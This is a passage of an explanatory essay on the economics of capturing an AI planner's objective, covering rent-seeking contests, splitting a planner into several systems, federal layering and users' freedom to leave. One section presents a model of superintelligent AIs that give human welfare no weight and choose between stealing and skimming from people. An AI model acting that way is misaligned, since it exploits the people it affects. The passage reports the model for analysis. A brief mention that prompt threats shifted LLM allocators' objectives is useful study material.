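# Competing AI systems or a single AI planner: which makes capture less valuable?

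## What is the prize in controlling an AI planner's objective?

An AI planner is an AI system that allocates resources or sets policy for a whole society. No country runs on one, though economists have argued for about a century over whether a central planner could match or beat markets, and advances in computing have revived the debate several times. A planner would need an *objective*, which is what its makers have built or instructed it to pursue, including how much weight it gives to different people's interests. Control of that objective would be a very large prize because whoever held it could shape decisions for everybody.

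Public choice economics, which studies politicians and officials with the tools economists use to study buyers and sellers, suggests that control of an AI planner's objective would be worth less if there were several systems and people could leave the ones that served them badly. A *single planner* is one AI system, or one body running it, whose objective governs decisions for a whole society. *Plural systems* are several AI systems with different controllers and objectives, among which people can choose. The difference is much like that between a town with one compulsory school and a town with five schools and open enrolment.

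### The planner with no interests

The single planner is an old figure in economics. Welfare economics, the branch that asks which allocations of resources are best, usually proceeds by writing down how well off each person would be under each possible allocation, adding the results into one number, and looking for the allocation that makes the number largest. In symbols, the planner picks the allocation $x$ that maximises

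$$W(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x),$$

where $u_i$ is the welfare of person $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that person's welfare receives. The planner has no $u$ of its own in the sum. It wants nothing for itself, and that is the benevolent planner assumption.

Holcombe (2019), in *Make Economics Policy-Relevant*, calls this figure the omniscient benevolent dictator and objects to all three words. Governments are not omniscient. For example, the right tax on a polluter equals the harm the pollution does to other people (an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision), and nobody can observe that harm exactly. Governments are not benevolent either, since elected officials want to win the next election and heads of bureaus want bigger budgets. And they are not dictators, because policy comes out of bargaining among voters, legislators,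 officials and interest groups, and even an actual dictator has to pay his supporters.

An AI planner might have better knowledge, and a law could give it a dictator's powers, but neither would make it benevolent. Benevolence would have to come from its objective, which people would write. In the public choice view, as Pierre Lemieux put it on the economics site Econlib in 2024, someone who looks after his own interest in private life continues to do so when he becomes a politician or a bureaucrat. This does not mean that everyone must be greedy. James Buchanan, one of the founders of public choice, said in his 1986 Nobel lecture, quoted by Cafe Hayek (2017), that the theory requires only that people place some positive value on wealth, income or position. That weak assumption is probably enough if the prize is large.

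Albania offers a small example of how an AI planner depends on the people who build it. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI assistant called Diella minister for public procurement and promised tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). A government agency, the National Agency for the Information Society, had developed the system. By August 2026 prosecutors were accusing senior officials of that agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, as IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported. Diella was not yet helping to evaluate tenders, though this was planned. Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reported that the investigation was still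 open in November. The prosecutors have not proved their case, and they allege that officials rigged tenders, not that they tampered with the AI.

### Rent, capture and exit

In a city that caps the number of taxi licences, a driver who would stay in the trade for 200 dollars a day might earn 350, because the cap keeps competitors off the road. The extra 150 dollars is a *rent*, meaning income or advantage above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. If the drivers' association hires a lobbyist to defend the cap, it is *rent-seeking*, or spending resources to obtain a rent instead of producing something of value. *Capture* is the turning of a system or regulator meant to serve the public toward a narrower interest, as when a taxi commission set up to protect passengers starts writing its rules to suit the licence-holders. Dissatisfied passengers can use *exit* by giving up on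 taxis and taking the bus, or they can stay and complain by writing to the commission or voting against the mayor.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats rent-seeking and regulatory capture as the same thing, and adds that the process need not be corrupt. This matters for AI because an engineer could bias an objective with a clear conscience. But it helps to distinguish the two terms, because a lobbyist can spend a fortune and still lose, and a regulator can gradually come to favor the firms it meets every week even if nobody spends much.

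When firms compete to become a protected monopolist, society loses whatever the resources they spend could have produced instead. Older textbooks left out this loss. They treated the monopolist's profit as a transfer from customers to owners, and counted only the sales that high prices prevent as a loss to society. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, explain how Gordon Tullock corrected this view in 1967, using a comparison with theft. A theft moves money from the victim to the thief without changing total income, but many would-be thieves have already put time and tools into planning it that could have been used productively. Economists model the competition for a monopoly as a *contest*, in which rivals spend to raise their chance of winning and do not get the spending back. In the contest that matters here, the *prize* is the total rent that goes to whoever controls an objective.

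### Max

The most concrete proposal for an AI planner is a thought experiment in *Max* (Parson, 2020), which asks whether an AI of that name could run an economy better than markets do. In this scenario, Max has unlimited computing power but limited data. People still choose what to buy, most production still needs scarce materials, and firms still exist.

Parson considers three designs. In the first, Max tells each firm what inputs it will receive and what it must produce. Parson rejects this because managers would know things that Max did not, and could use this to cut quality or take supplies for themselves. In the second, Max sets every price and leaves firms to respond. In the third, which Parson prefers, buyers and sellers agree on a price, and Max then adds a tax or subsidy to each transaction. Coal would cost more because of the damage from burning it, while goods that also benefit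 people outside the transaction would cost less. Max could also tax away the gains from market power, so a business that earns mostly rents might have to close.

That third design could perhaps work without anyone defining social welfare in full. Max could correct each price for its side effects and split what remained between buyer and seller by a fixed rule. Once Max treats a poor buyer differently from a rich one, however, somebody has to say how much better it is for the poor one to gain, and the objective has to go down on paper. Parson reduces the job to four numbers:

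- how strongly Max should dislike inequality;
- how much the future counts against the present;
- how cautious Max should be about bad outcomes;
- how much material consumption counts against other goods, such as a clean environment.

A legislature could enact the four values and revise them from time to time. Parson also considers election campaigns fought over them, juries of randomly chosen citizens, and an expert agency under instructions from the legislature.

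He then names capture as the biggest risk attached to the objective. Max is supposed to remove rent-seeking from thousands of separate markets, but choosing its objective would create, in his words, "a concentrated opportunity for rent-seeking that overwhelms all others". As a toy example, suppose a planner divides a yearly budget $B$ among groups to maximize a weighted sum of their welfare, where each group's welfare is the logarithm of what it receives and the weights $w_i$ sum to one. It then gives each group $x_i = w_iB$, a share equal to its weight. With a budget of one trillion dollars, a group that raises its weight from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, a change few people would notice, gains a billion dollars a year, and the other groups together lose the same amount.

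Parson's four numbers are partly a defence against this, since none of them refers to a particular group or firm. It would be hard to write a subsidy for one steelmaker into a general dislike of inequality. But he concedes that many technical steps lie between the four numbers and the tax on a particular sale. Somebody must estimate, for example, how much a tonne of fertiliser harms a river, and the manufacturer would prefer a low estimate. Parson can offer only vigilance, transparency and a right of appeal against influence at that level.

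Control of Max is also more valuable because its authority over the transactions it covers has to be exclusive. If people could trade on a black market, or across a border where its taxes did not apply, they would undo its corrections. The state must therefore prevent such trade for Max to work, so people overcharged by a captured Max could not avoid it by trading elsewhere.

An AI planner would have an objective even if nobody wrote one down. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models of that year each act as sole allocator, assigning jobs one by one to a community of 12 smaller language models. Giving jobs to the most capable recipients raised the return on cost, while spreading them around raised equality. Nobody told the allocators how to weigh the two, and they weighed them differently. On a fairness scale where 1 means equal shares,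 they scored from 0.415 to 0.637, all below the 0.817 of a random draw. Threats and temptations in the prompt pushed them toward fairer and less efficient allocations. The jobs were reading-comprehension and mathematics questions, which are very different from a national budget, but each allocator still had an objective in practice, and outsiders could shift it through the prompt.

### Voting it out, and walking away

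Lemieux raised a different difficulty on Econlib later in 2024. He could easily imagine a machine controlling a budget better than governments do, and he thought the ordinary citizen already has almost no influence over the state. But he thought an AI government could hardly reproduce the main advantage of a working democracy, the power to vote out leaders once they have harmed a large majority. Citizens might shape the machine at the start, by training it, or unplug it at the end.

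Parson's design partly answers this, because voters could dismiss the legislators who set the four numbers. Since voters cannot leave, dismissal is most of the protection they have. It would be harder to dismiss whoever estimated the harm from fertiliser, because voters would not know that anything had happened.

Controlling an AI that governs is different from controlling an AI product that everyone happens to use, even if the two run on the same software. Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, argues that the real conflicts over AI are about who chooses its objective, and that the choice falls to whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that go into it. His example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk controls, which by mid-2025 was regularly producing far-right and antisemitic posts. Kasy locates the owner's influence mainly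 in the later stage of training, when human ratings steer the model's answers. That influence is valuable, but a user who dislikes the result can switch to a competitor's chatbot, and the owner cannot tax users who switch.

The owner of an AI product comes close to holding a planner's power if leaving the product means losing years of records, or if courts, banks and ministries all run their decisions through it. Parson himself describes a route to Max in which private systems grow until a few firms control a large part of the economy, and the state then takes them over.

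### What could shrink

"A smaller prize" can mean that the winner gains less, that the rivals spend less on the contest, or that everyone else suffers less. People who argue about capture tend to switch between these meanings, but a prize can be smaller in one sense and not in the others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a town gives one firm the sole right to run taxis. The firm overcharges passengers by 10 million dollars a year, and passengers lose another 2 million in the value of trips they no longer take. Two rivals for the licence spend 3 million each on lobbying. Then the mayor lets it be known that his cousin will have the licence whatever anybody does, and the lobbying stops. Later a newspaper takes an interest. The council ends the taxi monopoly and instead pays the cousin 15 million to run near-empty buses, which cost him 11 million, while competitors spend 2 million trying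 to get the contract from him. (The buses are Tullock's example, which Hillman and Long repeat: an open gift would attract scrutiny, so politicians hand over the favour in a wasteful disguise.)

| Arrangement | Winner's rent | Spending on the contest | Loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi monopoly, open to lobbying | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Taxi monopoly, reserved for the cousin | 10 | 0 | 12 |
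| Near-empty buses | 4 | 2 | 15 |

*Millions of dollars a year; the buses are assumed to be of no use to anyone.*

Reserving the licence for the cousin ends the contest but does nothing for passengers. The buses cut his gain by more than half, yet leave the town worse off than before. Splitting one AI planner into five could go wrong in similar ways. Each planner might be worth less to capture while five sets of lobbyists together spent more. The total would depend on the rules of the contest, and economists have formulas for calculating it.

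### The argument and the objection

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two opposite dangers from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). One is a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI to watch and control its citizens. The other is an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its standing to private actors with powerful AI. The argument for competing AI systems starts from the first danger, and the main objection to them starts from something close to the second.

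According to the argument, control of an objective is worth what the controller can take from the people under it. With several systems, each controller reaches fewer people, and those who are badly treated can move to another system, so a controller can take no more from them than they would lose by switching. Someone who wanted the whole prize would have to capture several objectives instead of one. Hillman and Long make the related observation that rent-seeking is easier in autocracies partly because there are fewer decision-makers to influence.

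The objection is that having several systems gives up what made the single planner attractive. Max could put a price on harm to third parties because its authority covered everyone. A system that answers only to its own users has little reason to do so, and they may leave if it tries. Developers face the same problem. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) points out that private investors in AI may not bear all the costs when their systems harm other firms. Rivals may also race, each cutting safety work for fear that another will arrive first. On this view, having several systems could reduce what any one controller can steal but still leave people worse off than a single planner would.

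## Does splitting one planner into several reduce the spending to capture it?

Splitting one planner into several does not by itself reduce total spending on capture. In the standard economic model of a contest, rivals spend as much in total on five planners worth 20 each as on one planner worth 100. The total falls only if the split also changes something else, such as how much a controller can take from people or how many rivals compete for each system.

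### Tullock's contest

In the standard model, which Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each contender decides how much to spend before learning what the others have spent. A contender's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, just as buying 30 of the 100 tickets sold in a raffle gives a 30 per cent chance. Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies the same framework to election advertising, lawsuits, wars and bids to host the Olympic Games.

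Write $V$ for the value of the prize, $x_i$ for what contender $i$ spends, and $X$ for what all the contenders spend together. Contender $i$ can expect to gain

$$V\frac{x_i}{X} - x_i.$$

An extra dollar buys a little more chance of winning, and each further dollar buys less than the one before. By calculus, the next dollar raises the chance by $(X-x_i)/X^2$. The contender goes on spending until that extra chance is worth exactly the dollar it costs:

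$$V\frac{X-x_i}{X^2} = 1.$$

If there are $n$ contenders and they are all alike, each spends the same amount $x$, so $X = nx$ and the condition becomes $V(n-1)/(n^2x) = 1$. Therefore

$$x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}V \qquad\text{and}\qquad X = \frac{n-1}{n}V.$$

These amounts form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no contender can do better by changing only its own spending.

Suppose four industry groups want to set the objective of Max, Parson's AI planner, and control would be worth 100 million dollars a year to any of them. Each spends 18.75 million, for a total of 75 million. A one-in-four chance of 100 million is worth 25 million on average, so each group expects to come out 6.25 million ahead. All four would do better to spend nothing and draw lots, but then any one of them could win control by spending a few dollars. A group that cut its spending to 10 million while the others did not would do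 worse, because its chance would be worth only about 15 million, leaving it about 5 million ahead.

Total spending as a share of the prize, called *dissipation*, is 75 per cent here. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) gives 50 per cent for two contenders and 90 per cent for ten. As the number of contenders grows, each spends less but their total spending rises. The paper also describes a contest in which the highest spender always wins. In that contest, rivals together spend the full value of the prize on average, however many of them there are.

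### Five systems instead of one

Now replace Max with five systems, each in charge of a fifth of the economy and each worth 20 million a year to whoever controls it. (All the money below is in millions of dollars unless stated otherwise.) The same four groups pursue all five. On each system a group spends 20 × 3/16, or 3.75, so the four together spend 15. Five times 15 is 75, exactly what they spent on Max. With $k$ systems the total is

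$$k \times \frac{V}{k} \times \frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}V,$$

and the number of systems cancels out. A contender's chance depends only on how its spending compares with its rivals' spending, so when the prize falls to a fifth everybody spends a fifth as much, and there are five such contests.

The split does change who gets control. Before the split, one group was certain to control all of Max. If separate draws decide the five contests, the chance that a single group wins all of them is 1 in 256. Someone who fears tyranny more than wasted money might think this is reason enough to split the planner, even though total lobbying spending stays the same.

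Leppälä (2021) proves a similar result for contests with several winners in *A partially exclusive rent-seeking contest*. Breaking one large contest into identical smaller ones leaves total spending unchanged, as long as the expected number of winners stays the same. He contrasts this with two earlier models in which the better arrangement depends on how the rules pick the winners, so neutrality is a useful starting assumption that does not hold for every contest.

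Splitting the planner reduces spending only if we drop one of the assumptions. Suppose first that people can leave a system that treats them badly, and that the threat of losing them halves what a controller can take. Each system is now worth 10, the four groups together spend 7.5 on it, and the total across all systems is 37.5. Dissipation is still 75 per cent of the prize, so spending falls only because the prize is smaller.

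Suppose instead that nobody can leave, but each system attracts only two of the four groups. One system might run farm subsidies and another hospital budgets, and hospital suppliers would gain little from influencing farm subsidies. Two contenders together spend half the prize, or 10 per system and 50 in all. But the winners still take the full 20 from the people under each system, and the saving comes entirely out of the lobbyists' income and does nothing for anybody else.

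Splitting could also bring in more contenders. A regional builder with no hope of influencing a national planner might think it could influence a regional one. If six contenders pursue each system, total spending rises to 83.3.

| Arrangement | Prize per system | Contenders per system | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planner | 100 | 4 | 75 |
| Five systems, nothing else changed | 20 | 4 | 75 |
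| Five systems, exit halves each prize | 10 | 4 | 37.5 |
| Five systems, fewer contenders | 20 | 2 | 50 |
| Five systems, exit and fewer contenders | 10 | 2 | 25 |
| Five systems, local contenders join in | 20 | 6 | 83.3 |

*Millions of dollars a year, with invented prizes.*

### When the set is worth more than its parts

In the table, a group that wins all five systems gets five separate prizes of 20. But controlling all five is probably worth more, because people would have no other system to turn to. Suppose this adds 100, making the full set worth 200. A single planner would also be worth 200, since it has no competitors, and four groups would spend a total of 150 trying to capture it.

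With five separate contests, the bonus hardly affects spending. Money spent on one system helps win the bonus only if the same group also wins the other four, which has a 1 in 256 chance. The bonus therefore adds only about 0.4 to the value of each system. Total spending comes to about 76.5, so the split cuts spending almost in half.

The saving disappears if the winners can combine their systems afterwards. If they merge, or sell to one buyer, and share the bonus equally, each system is worth 40 to whoever wins it, and total spending returns to 150. Spending also returns to 150 if one campaign can capture all five systems at once, because the groups are then competing for a single prize of 200. So if the set is worth much more than its parts, a rule that stops the winners from combining may matter as much as splitting the planner.

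### Fighting at two levels

In federal systems, groups fight twice, once over what each region gets and again over who gets it within the region, so it seems natural to expect more waste. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts wrote in 1990 that new levels of executives create more openings for self-interested interference.

Wärneryd came to the opposite conclusion in *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization* (1997; published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 1998). He treated politics as a costly fight over shares of national income and showed that people spend less in total on the fight under a federal hierarchy than in a single, centrally governed jurisdiction.

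An example with four people competing for 100 shows where the saving comes from. In a unitary state, they all compete with each other and spend 75 in total, as before. In a federal state, they live in two regions of two people each. The regions compete first, and then the two people in the winning region compete for what it won.

It is easiest to start from the end. Two people fighting over 100 spend 25 each. Each has an even chance of the prize, worth 50, and so expects to keep 25 after costs. That makes a regional victory worth only 25 to each resident, because they know what will follow it. If region A spends $Y_A$ and region B spends $Y_B$, a resident of A stops contributing when

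$$25\,\frac{Y_B}{(Y_A+Y_B)^2} = 1.$$

The same holds in B, so each region spends 6.25. Spending is 12.5 in the first round and 50 in the second, for a total of 62.5 instead of 75.

Part of the saving comes from free riding, because a resident who pays for the regional campaign also benefits the neighbour, who would rather let somebody else pay. The rest comes because the prospect of the second fight makes winning the first less attractive.

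*Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (Münster 2004) lists three assumptions behind Wärneryd's result: the regions fight first, the size of the prize is fixed, and the same kind of contest applies at both levels. The case above meets all three. Its payoffs also match the formula in *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests* (Dasgupta and Gupta 2024), which derives Wärneryd's result as a special case. Each person expects to gain 9.375 under the federal arrangement and 6.25 under the unitary one.

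The same reasoning applies inside organisations. Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd (2007), in *Distributional conflict in organizations*, compare a university where all professors compete for one research fund with a university where faculties compete for budgets and professors then compete within their faculty. They prove that professors always spend less on the contests within faculties than they would on a single contest among all of them (50 against 75 in the four-person case). Whether the university with faculty budgets wastes less overall depends on how much the faculties spend competing with each other. Müller and Wärneryd (2001), in *Inside versus outside ownership*, found that outside owners can reduce the losses from infighting among a firm's managers even if all they do is add another level of conflict.

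However, this saving can disappear when a representative fights for each division. Inderst and his colleagues find that layers can still save money in that case. With two regions of two residents each, the result depends on what the representatives want. A representative who cares only about his own eventual share behaves like any other resident, and total spending stays at 62.5. A perfectly loyal one counts the gains of both residents, so he fights for 50 instead of 25, and the total returns to 75. An empire-builder, who treats the whole regional budget as his own prize, raises the total to 100.

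The effect of splitting also depends on timing. Münster shows that if people fight at both levels at the same time, and the contests are equally sensitive, the number of groups doesn't change total spending. In the four-person case, they spend 50 inside the regions and 25 between them, for the same total of 75. Nobody spends less in the regional contest to avoid provoking the neighbours, because the neighbours have already chosen what to spend. Münster corrects a footnote in which Wärneryd said the timing was unimportant.

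Dasgupta and Gupta compare every order in which two equal groups could fight each other and settle their internal disputes. Among the orders that leave both groups a chance of winning, spending is lowest when the groups fight each other first. But when groups choose the order themselves, they fight both contests at once, which leads to as much spending as any order in the study. This makes Wärneryd's result harder to apply to AI. If a government divided a national budget among regional AI planners, it would be hard to make local interests wait for that division before fighting over their own planner's objective.

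Dasgupta and Gupta add that there is no general case for decentralisation when the groups differ in size, since the single contest may then be better for some people even though it wastes more. Wärneryd's regions compete only for money, whereas Gordon and Landa (2020), in *National Conflict in a Federal System*, consider states that want different policies and whose choices affect one another. They find that polarisation over national policy may be higher in a federal system than in a unitary one. AI systems whose decisions affect one another's users look more like those states than like Wärneryd's regions.

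Letting a committee control a single planner's objective might also discourage lobbyists, bringing some of the saving from splitting without reducing the planner's authority over everyone. Hillman and Ursprung cite a 1984 finding by Roger Congleton that people spend more on rent-seeking when one ruler hands out favours than when a committee does.

### The cost of taking part

So far, joining a contest has cost nothing beyond what a contender chooses to spend. In practice, a group that wants to influence an AI planner must first hire people who understand it. Suppose this costs 2 for each system. Each contender in a field of $n$ expects to gain $V/n^2$ before paying to enter. With four groups, that is 6.25 in the contest for Max, so all four enter. For a system worth 20 it is only 1.25, so the fourth group doesn't enter. The other three each expect to gain 2.2, which is enough to cover the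 entry cost.

The three spend 13.3 on each system, or 66.7 over all five, which is less than the 75 spent on the single planner. But there are now 15 entry fees instead of four, so the total cost rises from 83 to 96.7. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, make the general point that when fees keep the field small, the fees themselves use up part of the prize. They also show that with many potential entrants and very small fees, fees and spending together use up almost all of it.

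It matters who drops out. A large company with an AI policy department may be able to use it to influence all five systems at little extra cost, while a patients' association has to start from scratch for each one. Even without fees, a contender whose money buys less influence may give up. By Corchón's formula, if three contenders each pay $1 for a unit of influence, a fourth who has to pay $1.50 or more will spend nothing.

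Spending can also be misleadingly low when rivals are unequal. Suppose two rivals want a prize of 100, and a dollar from one counts three times as much as a dollar from the other. By Cornes and Hartley's formula, they spend 37.5 in total, compared with 50 if they were equals, and the stronger one wins three times out of four instead of half the time. Someone looking only at the spending would wrongly think the weaker rival had gained from the inequality.

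The weakest contender is often the public. Take Max's estimate of the harm that fertiliser does to a river. Suppose a low estimate is worth 10 million dollars to a manufacturer and costs a million people downstream 20 dollars each, so they lose twice what the manufacturer gains. If each of them decides alone whether to contribute to a campaign, Hillman and Ursprung's formula for contests between groups gives a total outlay of

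$$\frac{v_1v_2}{v_1+v_2},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are what victory is worth to one member of each side. The million people fight like one person with 20 dollars at stake. The manufacturer wins almost every time, and the whole contest costs just under 20 dollars.

Real residents do better than that, because associations, newspapers and political parties take up their cause. But somebody at the newspaper has to notice the estimate first. One reporter might follow Max full time, but five planners would produce five sets of estimates, each affecting less money, and it would be harder to justify a reporter for each. On the other hand, if the five planners gave different estimates for the same fertiliser, people might ask why. It's not obvious which effect would be stronger.

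### The missing money

If Tullock's formula described real politics, lobbying would be an enormous industry. Four equal rivals for a billion-dollar favour would together spend $750 million pursuing it. Tullock noticed that actual spending seemed far smaller than the formula implies, at least in the United States, and economists now call this the Tullock paradox.

He had two main explanations, which Hillman and Ursprung defend. One is that politicians who answer to voters have to disguise their favours, as with the near-empty buses, so less reaches the recipients and there is less to fight over. The other is free riding, since groups do most lobbying and each member would like the others to pay. Both explanations fit democracies better than autocracies, where individuals can seek favours for themselves and rulers can grant them openly.

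A third explanation, from Leppälä, is that many lobbyists are not direct rivals. A steelmaker who wants a tariff and a farmer who wants a subsidy can both succeed, although a government will grant only a limited number of favours. Suppose four groups each want a different favour worth 100. If only one can win, they spend 75 in total. If the government relaxes its standards so that two can expect to win, then by his formula they spend 100. Dissipation falls from 75 to 50 per cent because the favours granted are now worth 200, but the groups waste more money than before. A low ratio of spending to rents is therefore poor evidence that little money is being wasted.

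Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, start from the fact that people usually value a second million less than the first. Contenders then spend a large share of a small prize's value trying to win it, but a smaller share as the prize grows. This could explain why lobbyists spend so little on huge rents while volunteers in laboratory contests often spend more than the small prizes are worth.

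It would also be a reason not to split a planner. In one of their examples, the value of winnings grows more slowly than the winnings. If the value grows with the square root of the winnings, a prize one fifth as large attracts about 45 per cent as much spending, so five of them attract about 2.2 times as much as the single prize did. This holds if different local groups fight over each system. A national group that adds up its winnings from all five would spend the same as before.

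Some of the missing money may be hidden. Hillman and Ursprung point out that governments that benefit from handing out rents have little reason to collect data on them. Researchers have instead relied on indirect evidence, such as whether capital cities have disproportionately many lawyers, upscale restaurants and golf courses. Leppälä notes that such indirect estimates are consistently higher than direct ones where both exist.

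Low spending to capture an AI planner would be good news if it reflects voters' willingness to punish an obvious favour, because that makes the prize smaller. But if the victims are too scattered to fight back, spending could be trivial even when the prize is huge.

That makes lobbying totals, including those of AI companies, a poor measure of what control of an objective is worth. Under Tullock's formula, the prize is worth the total spending multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, but this only holds for $n$ equal contenders. Suppose lobbyists spend 37.5 million a year on a system's objective. Four equal contenders would spend that much on a prize of 50 million, and two equal contenders would spend it on a prize of 75 million. Two contenders would also spend it on a prize of 100 million if one's spending were three times as effective as the other's.

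Total spending is a little more useful as a minimum estimate of the prize's value. Cornes and Hartley note that, in a steady equilibrium, contenders who can always stay out will not together spend more than the prize is worth. An analyst would still have to subtract money spent on other things, such as export rules or permits for data centres. A year-to-year rise is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that the prize had grown, that new contenders had arrived, or that the public had started to fight back.

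## When does the freedom to leave limit what a captured system can take?

The drop in spending when Max was split into five systems depends partly on the assumption that the threat of losing users halves what each controller can take. That threat can reduce the amount by half or more when leaving is easy and users have somewhere better to go. But when people need every system's approval, extra controllers make things worse. Many people affected by AI systems can't leave at all, because somebody else chose the system.

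### Towns that compete for residents

The argument began with local government. Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had pointed out that governments cannot easily find out how much to spend on public goods, such as defence, which everyone shares. People taxed according to how much they value a service would understate that value and let others pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that local services are different because people can choose their town. A couple with children might pick a town that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer one with a municipal course. Their decisions to move or stay reveal how much they value local services.

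To get this result, Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, know what every town offers, and have many towns to choose from. He also assumed that they live on dividends, so jobs don't limit where they live, and that nothing one town does affects its neighbours. In his model, each town has an ideal size and tries to reach it, recruiting newcomers when it is too small.

He then dropped the assumption of free movement and imagined that lifeguards across the country organise and win higher wages. Taxes rise in towns with beaches, and residents who don't much care for swimming must decide whether the tax saving would cover the cost of moving inland. The lifeguards' extra wage is a rent, and that moving cost limits it. If moving would cost these residents the equivalent of 300 dollars a year, the lifeguards can add up to 300 dollars to their annual tax bills without driving them away.

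### A government that keeps the surplus

The town officials in Tiebout's model want nothing for themselves, but Brennan and Buchanan assumed in *The Power to Tax* (1980) that a government cares only about the money it can keep. A government that raises revenue $R$ and must spend a share $a$ of it on public services keeps $(1-a)R$. If it raises 100 million dollars and must spend 70 per cent on services, it keeps 30 million.

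Suppose moving costs nothing, nobody prefers one place to another, and nobody can earn more in one place than in another. A government that keeps any surplus then loses all its residents to a neighbour that keeps slightly less. That neighbour loses them in turn, and so on until no government can keep any surplus, even though the rulers are as greedy as before.

Whoever controls a system can still take a surplus when people have a reason to stay. Someone who would pay 5,000 dollars a year to live by the sea will put up with almost 5,000 dollars a year of overcharging before she leaves. Brennan and Buchanan conclude that attractive places are the most exposed to overcharging, while places with "neither sunny beaches nor oil beneath the rocks" may escape it. Similarly, the further an AI system is ahead of its nearest rival, the more its controller should be able to take before users leave.

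In one of the paper's cases, everybody ends up under the same government because a larger population can share the cost of a public service. Yet that government keeps nothing for itself, because if it did, another could offer everyone better terms and they would all leave at once. By the same logic, a system that served a whole country could be worth little to a captor if leaving were really free and a rival were ready to serve everyone.

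Governments could escape this pressure by agreeing on a common tax rate. Brennan and Buchanan expected them to ask the central government to enforce such an agreement in return for a share of the revenue. They proposed making local governments raise their own money. They also saw advantages in having many small jurisdictions, since people move more readily over short distances and a cartel is harder to organise among many members. Buchanan had earlier seen mobility as a cause of inefficiency, according to *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs'*, a study of his unpublished comment on Tiebout.

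### The people who stay

When residents leave one of Brennan and Buchanan's governments, the ruler loses money. Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which made "exit" a standard term, describes a case in which exit put little pressure on managers. Nigeria's railways performed badly even though trucks competed with them. As The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts, the businesses most likely to complain had switched to trucks, and the managers didn't much care about the lost revenue because the government subsidised the railways. The remaining customers had lost their strongest allies in using "voice", Hirschman's word for staying to complain or vote.

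Managers like these may even want some people to leave. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to give the critics who trouble them most a limited way to leave. Whoever captured a public AI planner could do the same by letting a few well-informed objectors opt out.

Later work on Tiebout is more hopeful about the people who stay. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* uses a survey of more than 500 households to argue that an informed minority who shop around can keep every town competitive, which benefits residents who never look. Both accounts could be right. A town funded by local taxes needs those informed residents and cannot easily give them better policing than their next-door neighbours get, whereas a subsidised railway depends less on its customers.

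*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* from around the book's fiftieth anniversary, argues that leaders respond to dissatisfied members when leaving is easy or impossible, but less so when it is possible but difficult. One reason may be that a partial exit removes enough critics to weaken a protest without hurting the leaders much. In an article published after the book and under the same title, Hirschman noted that the book had generally treated leaving as involving no sacrifice except where loyalty held people back.

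### Superintelligences that compete for people

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies this reasoning to AIs that are far more capable than any human and that no government could punish. Each AI gives human welfare no weight but wants what people produce, which in the paper's example is zinc for making paperclips. Several equally strong AIs each dominate their own area, and people can move part of their production from one area to another.

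In each period the local AI can trade for the zinc, steal it, or "skim", which means taking less than it could so that people have no reason to leave. Trading pays it least, so it never trades. If it ever steals, people flee to a rival and do not come back. Four quantities decide what it does:

- $S$ is what it gets in a period when it steals;
- $T$ is what it gets in each period of skimming;
- $s$ is what it gets in each period after people have fled;
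- $\delta$ is its patience, meaning how much it values a dollar next period compared with a dollar now, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Stealing brings $S$ once and $s$ for ever after, while skimming brings $T$ for ever. Skimming is at least as good when

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta(S-s) \ge S-T.$$

The right side is what the AI gains immediately by stealing, and the left side is the income it loses in the next period, discounted for its impatience.

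If $S = 10$, $T = 6$ and $s = 2$, stealing gains the AI 4 now but lowers the amount it could take in each later period by 8, from 10 to 2. The AI therefore skims if $8\delta \ge 4$, or when its patience $\delta$ is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both plans are worth 12. At 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and stealing 28. At 0.3, skimming is worth about 8.6 and stealing about 10.9, so the AI steals and lets people leave.

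Thompson's AIs act for themselves, but the same arithmetic applies to systems that serve a human captor. The captor may be less patient, though. Thompson expects an AI to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up, whereas a captor might lose control next year. Suppose his patience would otherwise be 0.9, but each year he has an even chance of losing the system for good. A dollar next year is then worth only 45 cents to him, which is below the threshold, so he steals. Elections and prosecutors may remove him sooner, but that risk also gives him a reason to steal while he can.

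People can also deter a captor, unlike Thompson's AIs. In the simplest version of the model, where punishment still works, people punish a theft only if it harms them more than punishing it would. A captor who takes a little from each of many people might therefore get away with it.

### The lone ruler who also holds back

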